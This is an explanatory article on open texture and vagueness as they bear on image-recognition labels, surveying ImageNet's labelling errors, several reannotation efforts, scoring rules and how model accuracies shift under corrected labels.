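# Borderline and unforeseen cases in image and face recognition

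## What open texture is, and how a machine assigns a category

Image recognition is the automatic sorting of pictures into categories. An image classifier names what a photograph shows, a face matcher decides whether two photographs show the same person, and a content filter decides whether a picture is too violent or indecent to publish. People who check such systems need a ground truth, the answer they score a model's output against. This is easy to find for most pictures, but harder for borderline cases, where competent and informed people hesitate or disagree over whether a category applies, and for things that nobody had in mind when the category formed.

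The standard test of image classifiers is still ImageNet-1k, a 2012 dataset with 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images. When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, their annotators kept asking, "is a toy gun a toy (or a gun)?" Looking more closely at the photograph does not answer this, because an annotator may know that the object is plastic, that it fires nothing and which factory made it, and still not know which label to choose. The team decided to give toys, drawings and other imitations a special mark, a labelling convention that adds no information about guns.

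### Waismann's argument

The philosophical term "open texture" names a problem closely related to this one. Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle who had moved to Oxford, introduced it in "Verifiability", a paper for a 1945 London symposium. He was arguing against verificationism, the view that a statement has meaning only if observation could conclusively verify it. Margalit summarizes the argument in *Open Texture*. Nobody can foresee every situation in which a word for things in the world might be used, so no rules can fix its use in all of them. Sentences containing the word therefore cannot be conclusively verified, which means conclusive verification cannot be the test of meaning.

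*Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes at length the passage containing Waismann's first example, a cat. Someone believes there is a cat next door, goes to look, pats it and makes it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann thought that the existing use of "cat" does not settle whether this is a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. He made the same argument about gold, which seems a harder case because the lines of its spectrum appear to define it exactly. Suppose a substance looked like gold and passed all the chemical tests for gold, but gave off a new sort of radiation. Waismann answered the objection that such things do not happen by saying that they might, and that his argument needed only the possibility.

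Waismann held that a longer definition would not remove open texture, because people limit a concept only in the directions that matter to them at the time. They distinguish gold from other metals and from alloys, and stop there. A chemist who meets the radiating substance can add a clause about radiation, but the amended definition is as open to the next unforeseen case as the old one was. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, argues that this is because one can always add another detail to the description of a real thing, and any such detail might one day matter. Waismann exempted mathematics. Nobody can check every even number to test Goldbach's conjecture (that each one above 2 is the sum of two primes), yet the definition of a natural number leaves no doubt about whether something is one.

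Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. Since such an object need only be possible, a word may have open texture even if no contested object has ever turned up, and a survey of existing photographs might not reveal it.

Many philosophers would deny that "gold" has open texture. On the view that Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke popularized, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, and science can find out whether the strange substance does. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on gold, but they find Waismann's claim intuitively right for artifacts such as cars, chairs and houses.

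### Four reasons why a label may be unsettled

An annotator's hesitation looks much the same to an observer whatever its cause. One way to identify the cause is to ask what would resolve the hesitation.

Some images have a correct label that depends on a fact an ordinary viewer cannot see in the picture. Volkov and colleagues changed the label of one ImageNet photograph from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder". The two snakes look nearly identical to non-experts because they evolved similar features separately. The team confirmed the correction with a reverse image search, which led them to a wildlife biologist based in Utah.

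Vagueness is the lack of a sharp cut-off along a known scale. The title of a 2022 paper on ImageNet, *When does dough become a bagel?*, suggests a visual example. In a film of a ring of dough baking in an oven, the first frame shows dough and the last shows a bagel, but no frame in between marks the change. More facts about the crust would not identify one. Somebody would have to choose a cut-off, such as a certain number of minutes in the oven.

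The philosopher Mark Sainsbury argues in the lecture *Concepts Without Boundaries* (1990) that borderline cases alone do not make a word vague. He invents a word, "child*", which is true of people whose hearts have beaten less than a million times, false of those past a million and fifty, and undecided for anyone in between. This word has borderline cases, but their limits are sharp. The ordinary word "child" has no such limits, since no single heartbeat turns someone who is definitely a child into a borderline case.

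People may also be using different definitions of the same word. Two people could label a photograph of a tomato differently, for example. Shapiro and Roberts point out that a recipe book groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist has more reason to group them with oranges. The label is settled once somebody says what the classification is for, because the two sides aren't missing any facts or disagreeing about a cut-off on a scale. The toy gun seems to be partly a case of this, since a person who sorts by shape will call it a gun and a person who sorts by what it can do will not.

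Open texture proper arises when an annotator has to label a photograph of someone riding a hoverboard, using instructions for the class "vehicle" that are older than the device. Ogleznev mentions hoverboards and Segways in discussing "No vehicles in the park", a rule made famous by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The people who settled the use of "vehicle" knew cars, buses and trucks, and had no reason to ask about motorised boards. The example is imperfect because, as Ogleznev concedes, "vehicle" already had borderline cases such as roller skates and toy trucks, and one could argue that the hoverboard is just another of these.

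The word "mother" is a clearer example of open texture, though harder to show in a photograph. Shapiro and Roberts take it from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. Speakers could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, but medicine has made it possible for two different women to do so. A portrait of either woman with the newborn, even with the full medical file, does not settle which is the "real" mother, because nobody had needed a rule for that. Speakers can respond by deciding the case, letting the word take on two senses, or coining terms such as "gestational mother". Some openness may remain after any of these.

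### Is open texture a sort of vagueness?

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. He called "heap" and "pink" vague because people use them in a fluctuating way, whereas "gold" may have a steady use and still have open texture. He added that "vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot". People who need "tall" to be more precise can agree to apply it to men of 1.835 metres or more, a figure from Shapiro and Roberts. Nobody can write such a rule for gold, because nobody knows what kind of doubtful case will arise. But Waismann also linked the two ideas by calling open texture "something like possibility of vagueness", and commentators have argued over the phrase ever since.

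Ogleznev thinks it does no harm, because the possibility of vagueness is no more a type of vagueness than the possibility of error is a type of error. Shapiro and Roberts don't take a side. They note that "vague" has become a technical term, and that applying it to every kind of unsettled meaning would beg the question against some theories of vagueness, such as epistemicism, which holds that "tall" has a sharp cut-off and people just don't know where it is.

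The mere possibility of borderline cases does not distinguish open texture from vagueness. A word can also be vague because of cases that do not yet exist. There were no borderline strawberries in 1990, but Sainsbury argued in his lecture that "strawberry" was already vague, because he expected genetic engineers to produce a graded series of plants between strawberries and raspberries.

A better test is whether the new case falls on a scale that users of the word already recognise. Ben-Yami (2015), in *Vagueness and Family Resemblance*, illustrates the difference with two examples from Wittgenstein. If someone gestures at a patch of ground and says "Stay roughly here", the gesture fixes a region with a blurred edge, which a chalk line would sharpen. The rules of tennis, however, don't cover how high a player may throw the ball. Height has never been a factor in the game, so one cannot say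 that a metre is clearly allowed and a hundred metres clearly forbidden. A rule about height would therefore add something new to tennis.

In that paper Ben-Yami credited Waismann with care over the distinction, but was more critical ten years later. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann fails to separate semantic points (what a word's meaning leaves unsettled) from epistemic ones (what people cannot know), and that he is wrong to treat open texture as possible vagueness. The passage about the cat supports the first objection. When Waismann asks whether he can be "absolutely certain" that there was a cat next door, he is asking what he knows, and some hidden fact about the animal might show that he was mistaken. When he asks whether to go on calling the giant creature a cat, he may know all the facts and still have no answer. Wittgenstein was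 plainer about the word "game": "We don't know the boundaries because none have been drawn."

This seems to be a problem with Waismann's exposition more than with his idea. The definition in Shapiro and Roberts already rules out mere ignorance, since it requires that the facts, known or unknown, leave the matter open. The distinction matters to anyone labelling pictures because research could settle how to label the snake but not the hoverboard.

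### How a classifier reaches its answer

A supervised classifier learns from pictures that people have already labelled, so human decisions come before any computation. ImageNet's makers took their classes from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms, gathered candidate pictures through web searches and had crowd workers check them. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the workers judged whether one proposed label was present, not what the picture showed, which invites a "yes" for anything similar. In the paper's own experiment, annotators answered the same kind of question about other labels as well. For more than 70% of images, they accepted some other label at least half as often as the ImageNet one. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) describes a likely error involving the rare black-footed ferret. The top search results were probably domestic ferrets, and inexperienced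 workers approved them.

The computation itself is short to describe. A photograph enters the program as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. A neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable weights, turns the grid into one score for each class on a fixed list. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With K classes and scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

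p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

where exp(z) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The class with the highest probability becomes the model's answer. Suppose a model has only three classes and receives a photograph of a toy gun.

| Class | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| revolver | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.798 |
| hair dryer | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.178 |
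| cat | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.024 |

The answer is "revolver". During training, the program compares this output with the human label and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class. The penalty is 0.23 if people labelled the picture "revolver" and 1.73 if they labelled it "hair dryer". The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. The labels are the only part of the procedure that indicates what a gun is.

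The hoverboard fits no class on the list, so suppose that the same model gives it scores that are all 7 lower, at −4.0, −5.5 and −7.5. The probabilities are the same as before, with 0.798 for "revolver", because lowering every score by 7 divides the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom by exp(7), which cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so its probabilities don't show how well any class fits. Real scores will not all shift by the same amount, but whatever they are, the probabilities must add up to 1 across the K classes. The leading class therefore always receives at least 1/K, and the model always has a class to return.

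Volkov and colleagues found no object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 1,886 of its validation images, or 3.8%. A classifier limited to those classes still assigns one to each of these images, and any class it picks is wrong according to the new labels.

Engineers can soften the constraint by adding a class called "other", or by having the program withhold its answer when the top probability falls below a threshold. Detecting unfamiliar objects has become a research field of its own. But "other" is still an entry on the list, and people have to supply examples for it and choose the threshold. In the example above, a program with a threshold of 0.7 would still label the hoverboard a revolver.

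A classifier will return a label even for a picture of Waismann's giant cat, a case in which he thought competent speakers have no answer to give. The label extends the training examples to a new case, and it is unclear what, if anything, would make that extension correct. Waismann's own examples, a cat and a metal, suggest that this difficulty affects seemingly factual categories as well as value concepts such as "harm" or "cruelty". Do perceptual categories have open texture too? If they do, do they differ from value concepts in kind, or only in degree?

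## Wrong and missing labels in ImageNet

Some of the doubtful labels in ImageNet are mistakes, and many more are incomplete because they name only one object in a photograph that shows several. These problems have little to do with open texture, so anyone measuring how often a category itself is unsettled has to set them aside, and knowing how they arose helps with that.

### From search query to label

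ImageNet's makers searched several image search engines for the synonyms in each WordNet synset, or set of synonyms. They also searched for some longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", because WordNet's definition of the whippet mentions both dogs and greyhounds (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009, *ImageNet*). They then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate pictures per synset on average, but only about one image search result in ten showed the right thing at the time.

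Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the candidate pictures. Each worker saw a batch of pictures, the definition of the synset and a link to Wikipedia, and selected the pictures that contained the object. The makers wanted varied photographs, so they encouraged workers to ignore clutter, obstructions and the number of objects. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder synsets needed more votes. After two votes in favour and none against, the estimated probability that a picture showed the named animal was 0.97 for a cat but 0.83 for a Burmese cat.

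The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k come from an annual competition built on this collection. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain that the organisers chose synsets so that none was an ancestor of another in WordNet. The organisers gathered 50 validation images per class by the same method and gave each image one label.

The search query fixed the label before workers saw the picture, and they could only keep the picture or discard it. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a photograph labelled "picket fence" in ImageNet, with a groom, a suit and a gown in the foreground and a fence behind them. A worker asked whether the picture contains a picket fence will correctly answer yes. If a search for "gown" had returned the same photograph, the label would presumably have been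 "gown".

*When does dough become a bagel?* reports that 797 ImageNet validation images have an exact copy in the training set, always with a different label. ImageNet's makers had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not between classes. The paper could check 331 of the copies against a later, fuller set of labels, and for 219 of them the training label was also acceptable.

Russakovsky and colleagues, who made the dataset, checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%. Later estimates of the error rate range from about 6% to 20%. Much of the gap probably comes from what the checkers were asked. A checker who asks only whether a given label is acceptable will pass the picket fence, and may also pass an animal that closely resembles the one named on the label.

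### Earlier reannotations

Between 2020 and 2022, five groups re-examined the validation images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* used 10,000 of them. Models generated candidate labels, and annotators removed the implausible ones. Other annotators then picked one label for each distinct object and identified the main object. They found objects from more than one class in 2,156 images, or 21.6%. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. For nearly 40% of the images, workers who answered the original yes-or-no question about other labels accepted at least one of those labels as often as the official label, or more often.

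Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, reassessed the labels of the whole validation set. They kept the original label wherever six models all agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to rate. Five raters checked each image against up to eight proposed labels at a time, answering "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. The resulting 57,553 labels, called ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"), cover 46,837 images. The team discarded the other 3,163 images because no label survived. Judged against ReaL, the original labels are right for 90.02% of the images, and two models of the time scored slightly higher.

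Shankar and colleagues relied on fewer people with more training. Three of them judged 182,597 answers, which were all the distinct answers that 72 models had given on 20,000 validation images and 20,683 images from a newer test set. The team wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog competition judge about difficult breeds. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images.

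In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ImageNet's validation set for label errors. They compared the labels with a model's predictions and flagged 5,440 images as possible errors. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each image matched the official label, the label the model predicted, both or neither. The researchers counted an image as an error if fewer than three workers chose the official label alone. This was true of 2,916 images, or 5.83% of the validation set.

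That count is too low because it leaves out errors among the images that the program did not flag. Experts examined a sample of those and found problems in 16%, and the team raised its estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. But the team's definition of an error also inflates the count, because it covers images that show both the official object and another one, where the label is right but incomplete. More than half of the problems in the unflagged sample were of this sort. If one counts only the images for which the experts rejected the official label, their percentages imply an error rate of about 9%.

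*When does dough become a bagel?* examined the 676 apparent mistakes that a single strong model made on the 20,000 validation images, judged against the labels of Shankar and colleagues. A panel of five reviewed them and decided that about 44% were not clear mistakes, because the answer was right or debatable or there was a problem with the label. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car that had no other obvious sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a landmark bridge in the background and found that taxis there were the same model of car with the same design of number plate. Careful experts had already checked this set of labels, but they had judged only the answers that earlier models gave, so a new model could give a correct answer that nobody had considered.

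### ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues avoided this dependence on past answers by annotating all 50,000 images from scratch to create ReImageNet. They recruited and trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, none a specialist in the animals and plants that make up many of the classes. The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that nobody had to remember them all. Before starting on a group, an annotator looked through its pictures and wrote a working definition of each class.

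For each image, the software displayed boxes from an object detector and the 20 classes ranked highest by OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. Annotators could accept, change or ignore each suggestion. They drew a box around each object and gave it one or more labels. They could also mark an object "not sure" or record that the image contained no ImageNet class. The team occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them and compared the results.

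At publication, annotators were still making a second pass over finished images, using the final guidelines and suggestions from multimodal language models, which accept images and answer in free text. The team expected only minor changes. It also acknowledged some sources of bias: all the annotators have a European background, and the models' suggestions may influence what they label.

The team reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images are multi-label (more than one class is correct), and 3.8% contain no object from any class. These groups overlap, as the full counts show.

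| Classes present in the image | Original label correct | Original label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 | 31,448 |
| More than one | 15,279 | 1,387 | 16,666 |
| None | – | 1,886 | 1,886 |
| Total | 43,964 | 6,036 | 50,000 |

The wrong labels add up to 2,763 + 1,387 + 1,886 = 6,036, which is 12.1% of 50,000. This includes the 3.8% of images with no valid class, so adding the two percentages would count those images twice. The other 4,150 images show something from the list of classes but have the wrong label. For example, one image labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

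Incomplete labels are much more common than wrong ones. For 15,279 images, or 30.6%, the original label is correct but leaves out at least one other class. Only 57% of the images have an original label that is both correct and complete.

Most of the incomplete labels seem to involve doubt about the task rather than about a concept. In a photograph of a mouse on a desk, both objects are clearly identifiable, but it may be unclear whether the label should name the main object or can name either one. People can settle that by agreeing on an instruction, although deciding which object is the main one still takes some judgment.

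### How small an object counts?

The multi-label rate of 33.3% is well above the earlier rates of 14.9% (Beyer and colleagues), 18.2% (Shankar and colleagues) and 21.6% (*From ImageNet to Image Classification*). Volkov and colleagues also list a rate of 11.0% for Northcutt and colleagues, but it is not comparable because it is a share of the 5,440 flagged images, not of all 50,000. It counts the 597 images in which most workers saw both of the labels offered.

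Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher rate to having started by labelling every visible object. These included a T-shirt and a sock on distant people in a photograph of a fountain, and a minivan and its wheel in a photograph of a balloon. Such objects may be only a few dozen pixels across, and annotators could recognise them only by zooming in and guessing from the context. The labels came to depend on how hard each annotator had looked, so the team changed the rule. Annotators now label what a person notices on first viewing the image, which the team also describes as within five seconds.

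The choice of rule can change the multi-label rate a great deal. Of the 16,666 multi-label images, 8,463 have exactly two labels. If a stricter rule removed one label from each of these and changed nothing else, the rate would fall to 16.4%, which is in the range of the earlier studies. How noticeable an object is varies by degrees, with no natural cut-off, so "noticeable at first viewing" is vague in the sense of the previous section. The five seconds are a stipulation, a rule the team adopted rather than a fact it discovered. It therefore seems wrong to ask which study found the true rate.

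The error rate probably depends less on this choice, but it does depend on it. For example, an original label that names something tiny in the background is correct if annotators count everything visible, but may be wrong if they count only what stands out.

### Scoring a model against several labels

The usual measure of a classifier is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its highest-scoring class matches the single official label. This penalises a model for answering "gown" when the label is "picket fence". The ImageNet competition also used top-5 accuracy, a more lenient measure that counts a model as right if any of its five best guesses matches the label. Shankar and colleagues point out that ImageNet has exactly five classes of turtle, so a model can list all five and be right about any turtle without being able to tell them apart.

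Beyer and colleagues proposed ReaL accuracy instead. The model gives one answer, which is correct if it appears anywhere in the image's set of labels. Volkov and colleagues added an allowance for pairs of classes that mean the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". Let L_i be the set of labels for image i, and let E be the list of equivalent pairs. The set of acceptable answers is

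L_i* = L_i together with every class that E pairs with a member of L_i

If p_i is the model's answer, its score α_i is 1 when p_i is in L_i* and 0 when it is not. The accuracy over a set of images I is

Acc = (sum of α_i over all images in I that are not in N) / (number of images in I that are not in N)

where N is the set of images with no valid class, which drop out of the calculation.

One photograph in ReImageNet has the original label "computer mouse". Its new labels are computer mouse, space bar, desk, sweatshirt, computer keyboard, cellular telephone, T-shirt and window shade. A model that answers "desk" scores 0 under the original label but 1 under the new ones. Any of the eight new labels would score 1, even "window shade", and the model loses nothing for omitting the other seven.

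New labels can also lower a model's score on an image. If the same model answers "pier" for the photograph of the suspension bridge, it scores 1 under the old label and 0 under the new ones. Its accuracy over these two images is 50% under both sets of labels, even though its score on each image has changed. Overall accuracy can therefore stay almost the same when many individual scores change.

### What happened to the models' scores

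Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that have at least one valid class. The table shows results for five of the models. The last column shows accuracy on the 2,763 images that contain a single class and whose original label was wrong.

| Model | Type | Old labels | New labels | Change | Where the old label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 46.11% |
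| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 45.71% |
| SigLIP2 | contrastive vision-language model | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 | 42.96% |
| EffNet-L2 | supervised classifier | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 | 36.30% |
| EVA-02 | supervised classifier | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 35.58% |

The language models gained the most, while the supervised classifiers, which learned from ImageNet's own training labels, gained almost nothing. In the last column, the models rank in nearly the reverse of their overall order.

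One likely reason is that classifiers trained on ImageNet learn which of several objects in an image the label tends to name. Beyer and colleagues found evidence of this in the class "desktop computer". More than three quarters of the images showing a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct answers would match the official label about 30% of the time, but two strong classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. A classifier trained on ImageNet gains little when the scoring also accepts "monitor", because it already tends to give the official label. GPT-5.4 gains more because it more often names another object in the image.

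Trained classifiers also seem to reproduce outright errors in the labels, and the published figures allow a minimum estimate for EVA-02. It matched the original label on about 43,940 of the 48,114 images. Where the original label is correct, any answer that matches it also counts as right under the new labels, and EVA-02 has about 42,570 right answers on those images. So at least 1,370 of the matches must come from the 4,150 images with a wrong original label. EVA-02 therefore gave the same wrong answer as the label on about a third of those images or more, which can't be chance with 1,000 classes to choose from.

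The model may not have learned every one of these errors from its training labels. Some of the wrong labels are natural confusions, such as one desert snake for another, and a model might make the same mistake as a person because the two animals look alike. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the images for which workers had agreed on a different label. A large network called NASNet ranked first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal was bound to occur, since any answer that matches the old label is wrong under the new one, but it was surprising that the larger models matched the wrong labels more often. The team could not determine whether these models had learned errors from the training data or whether their designers had tuned them to the validation set over the years.

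The label errors don't mean that the trained classifiers are worse overall. Northcutt and colleagues found that the ranking of models barely changed over the whole corrected dataset. EVA-02 still leads GPT-5.4 by almost 14 points under the new labels, though the old labels exaggerated the gap, putting it at nearly 19 points.

### Errors in derived test sets

Other researchers have built many newer tests on ImageNet's classes. ImageNetV2, for instance, consists of new photographs collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in these tests without relabeling the images. They used GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP2, two models that tend to make different mistakes.

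The method begins with the ImageNet images on which both models give the same answer. According to the new labels, that shared answer is wrong 4.74% of the time. In ImageNetV2 the two models agree on 6,801 of 10,000 images, and their shared answer conflicts with the test's label 11.15% of the time. If the models are about as reliable on both sets, the excess must come from bad labels:

(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 ≈ 436 images

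By the same calculation, at least 2,861 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, and 433 of the 7,500 in ImageNet-A have wrong labels. Across six tests derived from ImageNet, the rate of conflict was 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate on ImageNet for the same classes. The team concludes that these tests inherit and amplify ImageNet's labelling errors.

The team calls these figures lower bounds, but they depend on the assumption that the models are equally reliable on all the images. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose makers selected photographs that classifiers get wrong, and for drawings, on which all ten models did worse than on photographs. The assumption is more plausible for ImageNetV2, but if the comparison used that test's original single labels, some of the 436 conflicts may be correct answers that name a second object in the picture.

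A direct check on ImageNetV2 also found many faulty labels, but it gives less support to the idea of amplification. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, a panel reviewed a sample of 100 apparent mistakes that the paper's model had made on ImageNetV2. In 47 of them, the model's answer was correct or the label was problematic, which is not significantly different from the 44% on ImageNet.

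## Class definitions that annotators had to settle

Sometimes an annotator knows everything relevant about the object in a photograph and still cannot choose a label, because it is unclear what the class covers. Correcting wrong labels and adding missing ones does not settle these images. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) examined several such classes in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, before the same research group began ReImageNet.

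### Four unclear classes

WordNet defines "tiger cat" as "a cat having a striped coat", but ImageNet's pictures for the class show striped house cats, small wild cats from Latin America, and tigers. The tigers are mistakes, since tigers have their own class, but they are common. OpenCLIP assigned 23.8% of the training images for "tiger cat" to the tiger class, and none of those for "tabby cat".

The wild cats labelled "tiger cat" may be oncillas, ocelots or margays. Kisel and colleagues think that people use "tiger cat" for these animals more often than for striped house cats. WordNet has a separate entry for this sense, but it is not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. So the label fits the wild cats in one ordinary sense of the term, but ImageNet's makers chose the sense that means striped house cats.

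The class "tabby cat" covers cats with "a grey or tawny coat mottled with black". Some dictionaries count stripes as a type of mottling, and most treat the tiger cat as a variety of tabby. A grey cat with black stripes therefore seems to fit the definitions of both "tabby cat" and "tiger cat", and looking more closely at its coat won't settle which label is right. OpenCLIP labelled 57.2% of the "tiger cat" images "tabby cat" and only 6.9% "tiger cat". When the researchers asked three chatbots whether the two definitions overlap, all three said they do, which led the researchers to ask, "what is the ultimate source for correct image labels?"

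"Notebook computer" used to mean a slimmer and less powerful machine than a "laptop", but people now use the terms interchangeably. WordNet's definitions don't separate them either, because a small portable computer that fits on a lap satisfies both. OpenCLIP classified 35.8% of the images in the "laptop" class as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks.

ImageNet clearly defines "sunglass" as a convex lens for lighting fires with sunlight, but the pictures in the class show sunglasses, so it has two classes for the same object. One could move all the pictures to "sunglasses" and leave "sunglass" empty, or keep them where they are and let both names mean sunglasses. Beyer and colleagues let raters accept both labels for the same picture, and later teams have also treated the two classes as one.

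All 50 validation images for ImageNet's "canoe" class show kayaks rather than canoes. Kayakers sit and use a double-bladed paddle, whereas canoeists usually kneel and use a single-bladed one. ImageNet has no kayak class. All 50 labels are wrong under the definition of "canoe" that Kisel and colleagues give. Renaming the class "kayak" would make them correct, but the new name would fit the training images badly, since most of those do show canoes.

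A class's name also affects how well some models score. Models like OpenCLIP match pictures with class names, and researchers can change those names without retraining the model. When Kisel and colleagues replaced "canoe" with "kayak", OpenCLIP's accuracy on the class rose from 48% to 100%.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change to the class "black-footed ferret". An expert hired by the team found that only one of the class's 50 validation images shows this rare species and that 40 show domestic ferrets. The team later renamed the class "domestic ferret", which raised the number of correct labels from one to 40.

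### Facts that the picture does not show

Volkov and colleagues compare two photographs of white cream on someone's skin. In one, stripes on the face and what looks like a festival in the background suggest body paint. The other shows a woman on a beach in a bikini and sun hat, which suggests sunscreen. They concede that either substance could be in either photograph and that their answer is an educated guess.

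These photographs may be as hard to label as the striped cat, but the doubt is about a fact they don't show, which is whether the cream was sunscreen. The tube it came from would settle that. More information about the cat would not help in the same way, because the doubt there is about which cats the labels "tiger cat" and "tabby cat" cover.

Scoring rules can obscure this difference. The 2026 paper by Kisel and colleagues lists about a dozen pairs of classes that count as equal, so a model may answer with either. Laptops and notebooks are on the list because the words now mean the same thing. Seashores and lakeshores are different places, but they are listed because a photograph seldom shows whether the water is a sea or a lake. Similarly, the inside of a library looks like the inside of a bookshop unless a cash register is visible. Jugs and pitchers seem to be a case of vagueness, since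 the paper explains that it is hard to tell when one becomes the other.

The pair "printer" and "photocopier" may be the closest thing on the list to open texture. These were separate machines until manufacturers began to sell machines that do both jobs. One could call such a machine a printer, a photocopier, both, or something new. All these pairs are scored the same way, so one cannot tell from the length of the list how many of the classes are unclear in themselves.

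*Incremental Image Labeling via Iterative Refinement* (2023) attributes confusing pairs of classes to the fact that ImageNet's makers defined classes only in words. That seems wrong for one of its examples, seashore and lakeside, because the words are clear enough and sample pictures would not show whether the water was salty. In its other example, some annotators labelled a car "sports car" and others labelled it "convertible". Clearer definitions might not help here, because a car can be both.

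### Rules for overlapping classes

Many of ImageNet's classes overlap, even though none is an ancestor of another in WordNet. Kisel and colleagues looked for overlaps by clustering the classes on which a strong classifier made many errors, then reviewing the clusters by hand. They identified 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. OpenCLIP correctly classified 73.5% of the validation images from these classes and 86.6% of those from the others. Some gap is unsurprising, since the search began with classes that another model often misclassified.

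ReImageNet's annotators studied these groups before they started work, and Volkov and colleagues gave them a rule for each way two classes can be related.

| Relation | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | laptop and notebook computer | Use either label; the scoring accepts both |
| Subclass | every agaric is a mushroom | Choose the narrower class; the broader one follows automatically |
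| Part | a space bar is part of a computer keyboard | Label both |
| Material | a cardigan made of wool | Give the one object both labels |
| Partial overlap | a wall clock that is also an analog clock | Give the one object both labels |

Under the rule for subclasses, an annotator who has chosen "agaric" doesn't have to remember to add "mushroom". The rule is only safe if everything in the narrower class also belongs to the broader one. Cardigans can be cotton and wall clocks can be digital, so annotators have to add "wool" or "analog clock" themselves when it applies. As a simplification, the team also treats every elephant as a "tusker", though some have no visible tusks.

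Other careful teams adopted different rules for the same classes. The panel behind *When does dough become a bagel?* took Siberian huskies to be a type of Eskimo dog, so it accepted "Eskimo dog" as an answer for a husky, but not necessarily "Siberian husky" for a dog labelled "Eskimo dog". Under their 2026 rules, Kisel and colleagues accept either answer for either label, because most pictures in the class "Eskimo dog" show huskies. Answering "Siberian husky" for a photograph labelled "Eskimo dog" can therefore be a mistake under the panel's rules but correct under the later ones.

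The panel also merged the weasel, mink, polecat and black-footed ferret into a single class, whereas Kisel and colleagues hired their expert to tell these animals apart. The ReImageNet project's paper gives the bathtub as a subclass of "tub", but its public description of the dataset, *ReImageNet*, lists the two classes as interchangeable.

### Definitions written after the pictures

The crowd workers who built ImageNet received a definition and decided whether each picture fitted it. Volkov and colleagues started with the pictures instead. An annotator first looked through the pictures in a class, without relying on its name, and consulted sources such as Wikipedia and iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked photographs of wildlife. The annotator then wrote a working definition and, if the old name was misleading, a new name. The labelling of individual images began only after this.

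Classes such as "tennis ball" were quick to define. "Ear" took more thought, because WordNet's entry refers to the spike of a cereal plant, while most of the pictures show corn (maize). Annotators discussed the difficult classes with the researchers in a group chat. Volkov and colleagues had no general formula for classes with mixed contents, but they strongly preferred revising a class's name to discarding pictures.

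The panel behind *When does dough become a bagel?* also used the validation images to decide what belonged in a class, even when the images conflicted with the panel members' own understanding of the word. It worked from a labelling guide by Shankar and colleagues, and the paper reproduces the entry for "bakery". Hardly anyone would ordinarily call a cake a bakery, but the guide counts a photograph of a single cake as one because such photographs are common in the class and ImageNet has no other class for cakes.

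Whether "canoe" or "bakery" is the correct label for a picture depends partly on what the picture shows and partly on what the class means. The boats in the "canoe" pictures are kayaks and the cake is a cake, whatever anyone writes about them. But if annotators choose a class's meaning to suit pictures that already carry its label, the label will tend to be correct partly because of that choice.

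The procedure is not completely circular, because a definition can exclude some of the pictures that prompted it. This is how ReImageNet's annotators could find that some of the original labels were wrong. Once annotators have settled a definition, the facts about an object usually determine whether it fits. The ground truth in these classes therefore depends on both the definition the annotators chose and the facts about the pictures.

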